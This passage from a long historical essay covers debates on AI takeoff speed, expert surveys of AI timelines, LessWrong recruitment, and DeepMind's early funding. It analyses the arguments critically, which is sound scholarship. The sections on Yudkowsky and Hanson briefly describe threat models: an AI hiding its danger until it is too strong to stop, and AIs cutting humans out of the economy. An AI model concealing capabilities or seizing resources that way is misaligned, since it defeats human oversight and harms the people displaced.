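The equation doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that growth must either fizzle or explode, since any *k* between 0 and 1 gives steady progress that does neither. A fast takeoff also doesn't require *k* to be above 1. If *c* were a hundred times larger, every time in the table would be a hundred times shorter, and plain exponential growth would produce a thousandfold gain in about eight months. This wouldn't have troubled Yudkowsky much, since he doubted that any such equation could describe a real takeoff, with its jumps and bottlenecks.

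The evidence on *k* is mixed. The hominid record suggests that returns did not fall sharply up to the human level. Chess programs that relied on search needed exponentially more computing power to keep gaining rank at a steady rate, while human players seemed to improve steadily with study. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI somewhere between the two might improve itself only ten times faster with ten thousand times the computing power. Hanson's evidence came from economies, where dozens of things speed one another up but the total still usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. That looks like a *k* of 1 with occasional increases in *c*, although smoothing over the jumps could make the same history fit a *k* above 1.

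The value of *k* also depends on how people measure intelligence. A chess rating, a count of discoveries and a processor's speed could each give a different value for the same machine. The two sides could not settle *k* by collecting more data until they agreed on a measure.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown at around 3 per cent and takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any economic growth in history.

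Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already be useful enough to transform the economy. Similarly, he expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he described the disagreement as mostly about what would happen before the first powerful general AI, since he expected weaker systems to have radically changed the world by then.

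He also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, he argued, so their lack of it doesn't show that useful intelligence appears suddenly. AI companies try to make every system useful, and should get some value even from the less capable ones. This reply is good if usefulness increases gradually as systems improve, but weaker if some very important skill, such as original AI research, stays out of reach until a system has all the parts it needs.

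Economic history gives Christiano some support. AI Impacts checked whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first completing a doubling that took at most four times as long. It found no such case after about 3000 BC. But the economy has gone through very few large accelerations, so AI Impacts had not many more cases to draw on than Hanson did.

Yudkowsky replied at length in 2021, in written conversations with Christiano that they later published. One of his objections was that the economy is full of bottlenecks. If regulators and property owners stop people from using AI to build houses or sell medicines, output may barely grow while the technology improves. The first AI that could act without anyone's permission would then arrive in an economy that had never doubled in four years. Even if the world passed Christiano's test because weaker AI had made everyone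 rich, one laboratory's system might still pull far ahead a few years later.

Yudkowsky also disliked Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. The remark is correct if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, say 2050, because a slow takeoff would then bring upheaval in the 2040s. Yudkowsky was counting from the present instead, and he called the remark disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later.

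This dispute rested on a disagreement about how progress usually happens. Christiano expected many competitors to invest heavily in anything valuable, leaving few large gains for one group to find. Yudkowsky thought inventors often leave large gains untouched until someone combines the necessary pieces. Examples rarely settle the matter. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it surprised the public, but a graph of its strength inside the company might have risen quite smoothly.

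Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on. The clearest difference they found was over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano gave a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025, but this is only mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had given it only about twice the probability that Christiano had.

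Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side, but reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Gradual progress can also be quick. The same blog's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from 20 per cent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

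### One chance or several

If Yudkowsky was right, people would get no useful warning. An AI's behaviour while it was weak would reveal little about what it would do once it was strong, and it would never be both visibly dangerous and weak enough to stop. This is why he insisted on finishing the theory of Friendly AI first.

Hanson expected developers, insurers, regulators and courts to have time to act. He compared a dangerous AI to a pit bull, whose owner should have to show that he can pay for any harm it does. Insurers who feared large claims would test for the risks and slow development where necessary. Competing developers could swap shares, so that none lost everything if another succeeded first. Hanson also thought that much of the urgency in Yudkowsky's case came from other people's disbelief. He thought that if most AI researchers had shared Yudkowsky's fears, governments would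 probably have regulated AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky thought humans would be in danger even if many AIs shared their improvements and took off together. Human brains could not use those improvements, so humans would be slow and unproductive partners, and he thought the AIs would gain by cutting them out of the economy. Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing humans would put those rights at risk. That risk might restrain the AIs, but societies have often taken one group's property while protecting everyone else's.

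Governments would also get very different amounts of warning under the two gradual views. In Christiano's slow takeoff, they would see output double over four years before they had to deal with a doubling in one year. That is enough time for them to pass laws and for safety researchers to study systems that are already causing trouble. In Hanson's new economy, output would double every month, so the economy would grow about four thousand times larger between one annual budget and the next. Human officials could do very little at that speed, so most of the useful preparation would have to happen before the new mode began or during the few years of transition.

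## What surveys and studies of past predictions said about timelines

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about takeoff without agreeing on when it would begin. By about 2010, the advocates had mostly stopped offering their own dates. In 2001, the Singularity Institute had forecast that its AI would probably be smarter than any person by 2008 or 2010. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote only that broadly human-level AI "may be created" this century.

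Advocates probably had several reasons for giving wide ranges. The early dates had passed or looked doubtful, and supercomputers had reached the lower estimates of the brain's power without any sign of a mind. Yudkowsky's argument about lead time also didn't depend on a date. Advocates may have wanted to seem respectable, too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, contrast Vinge, who thought the Singularity was bound to come, with Bostrom, who by 2009 called such a transformation likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. They add that Kurzweil's apparent mysticism led some people to distance themselves from the movement's language. A wide range is also harder to refute, because a prediction of "this century" can't be proved wrong until 2100, while Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 can be checked once 2030 has passed.

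### Ninety-five dated predictions

The advocates also had new evidence that naming a year was a bad idea. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied AI predictions made since 1950. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, which commissioned and paid for the data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

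Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using rules he listed in *AI timeline prediction data*. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with even odds, he used that year. For a poll, he used the median expert's answer, so a survey of dozens of people counted as one prediction. If someone predicted only when superintelligence, or something short of human-level AI, would arrive, he used that date unchanged. He also included his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207, though he no longer stood by it.

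The predictions varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years, but many predictions clustered around twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. One explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can prove the prediction wrong.

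Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they clustered at about the same distance into the future. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed. That rules out a forecast made in 1970 for 2050, for example, so failed predictions will tend to be short-range however people arrived at them.

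Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them, a pattern that Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had named the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) placed AI within five years before or after the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, nine or ten would have fallen in that range, so the data don't support the law. The test leaves open whether people like to place AI somewhere within their lifetimes, because a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years would probably expect to live for decades after it arrives and so fall outside the range.

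Their more general argument drew on research into when expert judgement is reliable. Experts do well at repetitive tasks that give quick feedback, such as estimating how long a familiar kind of project will take. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so experts had not learned from earlier mistakes in predicting when one would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also objected, as Yudkowsky later did, to forecasts that inferred a date for AI directly from Moore's law, and cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example. If AI needs new ideas, predicting when it will arrive is more like predicting when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been unable to do since the nineteenth century.

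### A misread column

The study's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of laypeople, came from misreading a column in its spreadsheet. Katja Grace (2016), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", and that no column recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. The "expert authority" label, which 62 predictions carried, meant roughly that an expert had given no further reasons or that a layperson had deferred to experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it.

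Under this sorting, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as laypeople and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong then divided the predictions by occupation instead, separating people who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that isn't limited to particular tasks, from other AI researchers.

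| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look quite different, although each is small. People who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more about it or because people who were already optimistic chose that work. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Every group except "everyone else" still tends to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The wide disagreement also remains, and the point about feedback didn't depend on the spreadsheet. The claim that expertise makes no difference fails, but Grace did not show that experts forecast better, and said that AI Impacts had no time to redo the comparison properly.

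### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Another problem with studying published predictions is that people who expect nothing soon have less reason to publish a date. A survey can reach people who would never have written an article on the subject. In about 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues, and only about 18 per cent of them expected adult human-level computing within twenty years.

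*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reported the survey that advocates came to cite most, which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran online in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "human-level" and "singularity", which they thought would put people off, and defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science continued "without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that such a machine would exist.

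They invited four groups: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. In the questionnaire, they described superintelligence as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The table gives medians for the dates and the probabilities of superintelligence, and averages in the last column.

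| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Probability of a bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
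| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

The 31 per cent is the average probability that respondents gave to an outcome that was bad on balance (13 per cent) or extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe (18 per cent). It is not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. On average, the most cited authors gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 8 per cent, and the AGI researchers gave it 24 per cent.

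The median dates leave out anyone who answered "never". This hardly changes the dates in the first two columns, but 28 people, about one in six, said they would never be 90 per cent confident. Counting them would push the last date beyond 2075.

Most respondents gave a low probability to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and even two years would be far slower than the takeoff of hours or weeks that Yudkowsky thought possible. But they didn't dismiss the subject as science fiction, since even the most cited authors typically thought superintelligence was as likely as not within thirty years of human-level AI.

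### Who answered

About two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. The AGI researchers supplied 42 per cent of the replies, which is why the overall median is 2040 even though the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The invitation mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in his next book, *Superintelligence*.

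Some sceptics chose not to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". To check whether the absence of people like him had skewed the results, they picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the group of most cited authors expected machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it much later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence of bias in these replies, but admitted that the sample was very small. The three who answered this fourth request may also differ from those who still did not respond.

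Of the hundred most cited authors surveyed, 29 replied, and roughly 15 of those gave even odds by 2050 or earlier. The share of the whole hundred who held that view could be anywhere from about 15 per cent, if none of the 71 others agreed, to about 86 per cent, if all of them did.

An older poll suggests that results depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, fifty years after the meeting there that founded the field, organisers asked participants for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41 per cent said more than fifty years, another 41 per cent said never, and only 7 per cent said within 25 years. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a higher bar than doing most professions, so the two polls don't strictly contradict each other. But citing the Dartmouth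 poll instead would have given a very different impression of expert opinion. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran a rival poll in 2016 for much this reason.

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows that at least some leading researchers thought human-level machines quite possible within a few decades, which was enough to rebut the claim that no serious scientist believed it. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions and that readers should not treat the answers as well-founded predictions, but they still thought the results were reason enough to study the risks.

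### From not knowing to acting

In their 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon started from the poor record of forecasts and argued that neither expert intuition nor hardware trends could be used to fix a date for AI. Progress might slow if chips stopped improving or the easy discoveries ran out, and it might speed up because of better data or a race to be first. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be 90 per cent confident either that AI would arrive this century or that it would not, which left a significant probability that it would. They admitted that this was a judgement and not a scientific result.

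Advocates also argued that uncertainty did not excuse inaction. A commenter in *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon intelligence explosion*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, reasoned that people have to decide whether to fund safety research, and that choosing not to fund it suggests they do not think AI is near. By this argument, even people who decline to forecast when AI will arrive rely on a forecast when they make that decision.

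This is right, but it doesn't settle which forecast to act on. Suppose the chance that AI arrives is the same every year from 2012 to 2100. If the total chance over that period is 10 per cent, the chance in the first twenty years is about 2 per cent. If the total is 90 per cent, it is about 41 per cent. Muehlhauser and Salamon's two bounds allow anything in between. A donor who invests her money at 5 per cent will have more than two and a half times as much to give after twenty years, and by then people may also know what advanced AI will look like. Waiting therefore looks sensible if the chance of AI arriving in those twenty years is 2 per cent, but reckless if it is 41 per cent.

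Whether more uncertainty makes the work more urgent depends on what someone believed before. A person in 2012 who was sure that AI would arrive in 2040, and who thought safety research would need fifteen years, could wait until 2025 to start. If she adopted the medians from Müller and Bostrom's survey, she would still see even odds of AI by 2040, but also a 10 per cent chance of it by 2022, three years before she planned to start, so she would have a reason to start sooner. For someone who shared the Singularity Institute's 2001 forecast and expected AI within ten years, the same wide distribution would have made the work seem slightly less urgent.

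Muehlhauser and Salamon were mostly addressing people who felt sure that AI was far off, and their argument is good against that view. It supports starting some research early. Calling unaligned AI the "most urgent problem in the world" also requires the claims about takeoff and the default outcome, and some reason to think that early research helps.

### The later surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly the same each time, so this is the best series available. The 2024 results came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the medians for all four rounds. The last two rows of the table come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts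 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

| Survey | What has to exist | Median year for even odds | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 or 28 |
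| AI Impacts, 2016 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 2042 | 18 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, other wording | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 | 74 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90 per cent or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |
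| The same, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition | 21 |

AI Impacts surveyed different people and asked about every task instead of most professions, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not mean that experts lost confidence between 2013 and 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, itself confuses the two definitions by attributing Müller and Bostrom's wording to the AI Impacts survey.

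Comparing the AI Impacts surveys with one another is fairer. If researchers always thought AI was a fixed number of years away, the median date would have moved eight years later between 2016 and 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier. The latest median, 18 years away, is within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found predictions clustering, but the 2016 median was 45 years away. More than half of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers seem to have responded sensibly to evidence, but a twelve-year shift after a year or so of visible progress also suggests that their earlier answers had little basis.

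The gap between the answers to the two 2024 wordings is harder to explain. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation, yet the medians are 56 years apart. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the two sets of answers and always showing the spread as well as the median. Combining them would give a later date than the usually quoted 2042.

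Low response rates remain a problem. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580. When Grace (2024) presented the previous round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15 per cent had replied and that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might never have opened the survey. The results may also be biased in the other direction, because staff at the leading AI companies now publish less and so are probably under-represented, and many of them may expect AI sooner.

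The 2024 respondents gave an average probability of 18.3 per cent to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average is close to the 18 per cent that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave to an existential catastrophe, but those respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

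The 2026 panel's date of 2050 is conditional, though people who quote it tend to leave that out. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these give roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, so the unconditional chance would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. That is about fifteen years later than the AI Impacts median, although the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

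The panel may be too cautious. In spring 2026 its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model from the AI company Anthropic. But short-range tests like this may not reveal much about longer-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the events of a single year about as well as people who expected it later.

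## Recruiting through LessWrong and the Singularity Summit

The advocates needed people who would donate money or devote their careers to reducing AI risk. From 2006 the Singularity Institute found many of them through Yudkowsky's blog posts, which were mostly about how to think. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where many speakers looked forward to the Singularity.

### Reasoning first, AI second

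Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky posted there almost daily until 2009. His posts, known as the Sequences, covered probability, cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), decision theory, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. They became the starting material for LessWrong, a website where readers could post their own essays and vote on one another's.

It may seem odd that someone who feared extinction spent those years teaching strangers to reason. His thinking went roughly like this:

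1. People may get only one attempt at a superhuman AI, as he had argued in 2001.
2. They therefore can't build several and see which ones work.
3. They have to get the design right in advance, and untrained people make predictable mistakes about things that have never happened.
4. Someone who has learned to avoid those mistakes is more likely to see the danger, and more useful in dealing with it.

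The last step assumes that the danger is real. Better reasoning leads people to a conclusion only if the conclusion is right, so a reader who finished the Sequences unconvinced might have misunderstood the lessons or might have applied them well. But the method was more open than the "memetics" of 1999, because Yudkowsky didn't hide where he thought the reasoning led.

One of his favourite examples, which he used in a chapter on biases for Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, shows how the lessons connected to AI. Researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture one oil-soaked bird and base their answer on how that makes them feel, whatever the number of birds. A reader who accepts this lesson will try to multiply when feelings don't grow with the numbers,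 and will then find Bostrom's 10³⁰ future lives hard to ignore. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone should multiply 10³⁰ by a guessed probability.

Some of the lessons worked against the institute. Yudkowsky warned in the same chapter that extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, since every detail has to be true. That warning applies to his own detailed 1999 story of an AI that polices the planet with nanotechnology.

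He also argued in many posts that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of an event happens in some branch of the universe, was clearly correct, although physicists disagreed about it. Part of the lesson was that a careful outsider can sometimes be surer than the experts. Readers who accepted this would find it easier to disagree with the many researchers who dismissed the idea of AI safety.

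Fiction reached people who would not have read essays on probability. In 2010 Yudkowsky began posting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry, raised by a professor, studies magic by experiment. Scott Alexander, who surveyed LessWrong's readers in most of these years, reported in *2011 Survey Results* that 18 per cent of them had found the site through the novel. In *2014 Survey Results* the figure was 26 per cent, while the share who had been around since the *Overcoming Bias* days had fallen from 28 to 14 per cent.

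The institute also brought readers together in person. In the summer of 2009, a group of them lived in a house in Santa Clara, California, and worked on the institute's projects. The institute then began taking visiting fellows year-round. In 2012, Salamon and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught the same kind of skills at multi-day workshops. By late 2014, 109 of the 1,503 people who answered that year's survey had attended one.

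The institute's own leaders had found short arguments about AI persuasive at once, without the training in bias that the indirect method relied on. Yudkowsky traced his commitment to a single page of Vinge, which he read as a boy. Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, was convinced by Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion before he had heard of the Singularity. He then recruited others through his blog, *Common Sense Atheism*. More of the 2011 respondents had come to LessWrong from it than from any other blog they named, although they numbered only 18.

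### What the appeals asked of a reader

Some advocates put the case for giving in terms of lives saved per dollar. At the 2009 Summit, Salamon gave a talk on the value of research into such risks, subtitled "A Back of the Envelope Calculation". In a similar calculation, if the donor from the earlier example gave $10,000 and saved an expected 30,000 lives, she would save an expected three lives per dollar. That is about 9,000 times as many lives per dollar as a health charity that saves one life for every $3,000.

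That example assumed that safety research as a whole could remove a tenth of the risk. If it could remove only a ten-thousandth, a thousand times less, the donor would still save a life for about $330, less than the health charity needed. The health charity would save lives for less only if the research removed less than about 1/90,000 of the risk. The comparison therefore looks robust to large errors in this assumption. But nobody had measured how much the research reduced the risk, and it could even have increased the risk if it made people more eager to build AI.

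Advocates also stressed how few people were working on the problem. As late as March 2012, Muehlhauser counted only one other major institute that worked mainly on existential risk, Bostrom's in Oxford. One more researcher can make a real difference in a field with only a handful, whereas one more cancer researcher probably makes very little. This argument is good if the field is small because people haven't heard of the problem, but weaker if many capable people have looked at it and decided they could do nothing useful yet, as did the AI researchers who told Yudkowsky to wait for actual AI.

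The Harry Potter novel supplied a moral attitude to go with this. Harry explains that heroic responsibility means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He doesn't accept that telling a teacher, following the rules or trying his best would excuse him. Applied to AI, this means not leaving the problem to professors or governments who aren't dealing with it. The idea can move a talented student to change careers, which a calculation alone rarely does. It also removes some useful restraints, because a person who feels responsible for everything has less reason to defer to others or to stay out of a race. Someone who expects every rival to build AI carelessly might conclude that he has to build it first, as Yudkowsky had planned to do.

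The last kind of appeal applied the lessons about bias to the listener's own doubts. In the chapter on biases, Yudkowsky complained that people "who would never dream of hurting a child" hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thought the subject put people into a different way of thinking, in which they dropped their usual standards. He also explained that people underrate dangers they can't remember happening.

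These are real errors, but a critic could explain belief in AI risk in the same way. Vivid stories make events seem more likely, many of the believers grew up on science fiction, and it is flattering to believe you are one of the few people who can save the world. Since each side can accuse the other of bias, such accusations do little to settle whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky knew this, and ended the chapter by cautioning that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit some known psychological error, so critics should deal with the facts first. A reader in an online argument could easily remember the list of errors and forget the caution.

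### Thiel, the Summits and DeepMind

In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, gave the institute $100,000, the sum Yudkowsky had once thought he could begin with. The institute held the first Summit that year, in cooperation with Stanford University and with Thiel's support, and ran it every year until 2012. It then sold the event and the name "Singularity Institute" to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The Summits gave the institute much of its access to scientists and business people.

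Thiel did not share the institute's fears. According to the journalist Hal Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*, he said at the 2009 Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. This view was closer to Yudkowsky's in 1996 than to Yudkowsky's in 2009.

Many of the speakers were hopeful too. The programme for August 2010 included talks called "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old Londoner with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He argued that engineers should borrow the brain's general methods, rather than try to write down all the rules of thought or copy the brain's wiring, as earlier researchers had. His example was the way the brain seems to learn by replaying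 experiences during sleep. His first slide carried the logo of DeepMind, a new company that nobody had mentioned in public before.

Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an excuse to get a minute with Thiel. Hassabis declined to be interviewed and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, so this account of his motives is second-hand. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which relies on reporting by the *New York Times*, places the pitch at a party in Thiel's home. Hassabis had come prepared to talk about chess, and told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although they have the same nominal value.

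It worked, and DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, many times what he had given the institute in 2006. Tallinn, sometimes described as another of the company's first backers, has said his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000 per cent, which would mean Thiel made about £70 million.

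The Summit gave Hassabis a route to an investor who would pay for research with no product in sight. It probably didn't persuade him to build AI, because he had been preparing to do that since his early twenties. Legg, one of his co-founders, had earlier advised making whichever powerful AI came first as safe as possible, and working inside a leading company was also a sensible way to act on that advice.

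The founders did take some precautions. One of Hodson's anonymous sources said that before the sale, the founders and Google signed an agreement that would give an ethics board control of any AGI they built. DeepMind has not named the members, though another source said all three founders had seats.

The institute had therefore helped to speed up the technology it feared. Nobody can know how much this mattered, because Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere. Two million pounds is not a large sum for an investor, but in 2010 few investors wanted to hear about AGI. Even a delay of a year or two would have had some value to people who believed that safety research was running late.

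### What LessWrong's readers believed

The reader surveys show how far the message had spread among people who had already found LessWrong. Alexander surveyed whoever chose to answer, and many were casual visitors. In 2013, for example, only 39 per cent had taken an earlier survey. Respondents were mostly young men, with an average age of about 27, and more than a third were students.

| Year | Replies | Median year for the singularity | Most feared bioengineered pandemic | Most feared unfriendly AI | AI's rank |
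| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 17.8% | 16.5% | 2nd |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Not reported | 23% | 13.5% | 3rd |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 | 22.8% | 14.2% | 3rd |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 20.6% | 16.2% | 2nd |

LessWrong readers generally expected the singularity to be decades away. Their median date had been 2067 in 2009, when only 166 people answered, and it was 2080 again in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. These dates are decades later than the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for human-level AI, though a singularity may come well after that, and about a fifth of the 2014 respondents left the question blank. In 2011 a commenter noticed that the median reader, aged 25, could expect to die about 19 years before the singularity. That doesn't fit the Maes-Garreau law, which suggests that people choose a date early enough to save their own lives.

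Respondents also feared pandemics more than AI in every year. One commenter thought the 2011 result looked bad for the institute, because 38.5 per cent of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5 per cent ranked AI first. He wondered whether the issue was too hard to grasp, the institute had explained it badly, or the respondents were right.

The question's wording may explain some of this. In 2012 Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2120 should not answer "AI", however much she fears it. A pandemic that killed 95 per cent of people might also leave survivors who could rebuild, which a hostile superintelligence presumably would not. A reader who ranked disasters by permanence, as Bostrom did, could therefore think a pandemic more likely and still give all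 her money to work on AI risk.

Committed members held views closer to the leaders' views. Another commenter scored 822 respondents to the 2011 survey by combining how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, and how many votes their posts had earned. People with higher scores were more likely to name unfriendly AI, gave an earlier date for the singularity, and thought a catastrophe more probable. The Sequences may have persuaded them, or people who already found such ideas plausible may have kept reading while others left. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

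In 2014, respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at an average of 3.9 out of 5. Those who agreed more seemed slightly less worried about a global catastrophe, which Alexander found weird. The label "global catastrophic risk" was probably misleading, because the median answer in that column was 80 per cent, the same as in 2011, when he had asked for the probability that humanity would *avoid* such a catastrophe. If he asked the same question in 2014, those who agreed more with the mission were slightly more worried, as one would expect.

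People who agreed with MIRI's mission also tended to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and drastically longer lives. These are separate questions, and Yudkowsky had argued for all of these views, so some readers had probably absorbed his conclusions along with his methods, although good reasoning may also lead to all of them.

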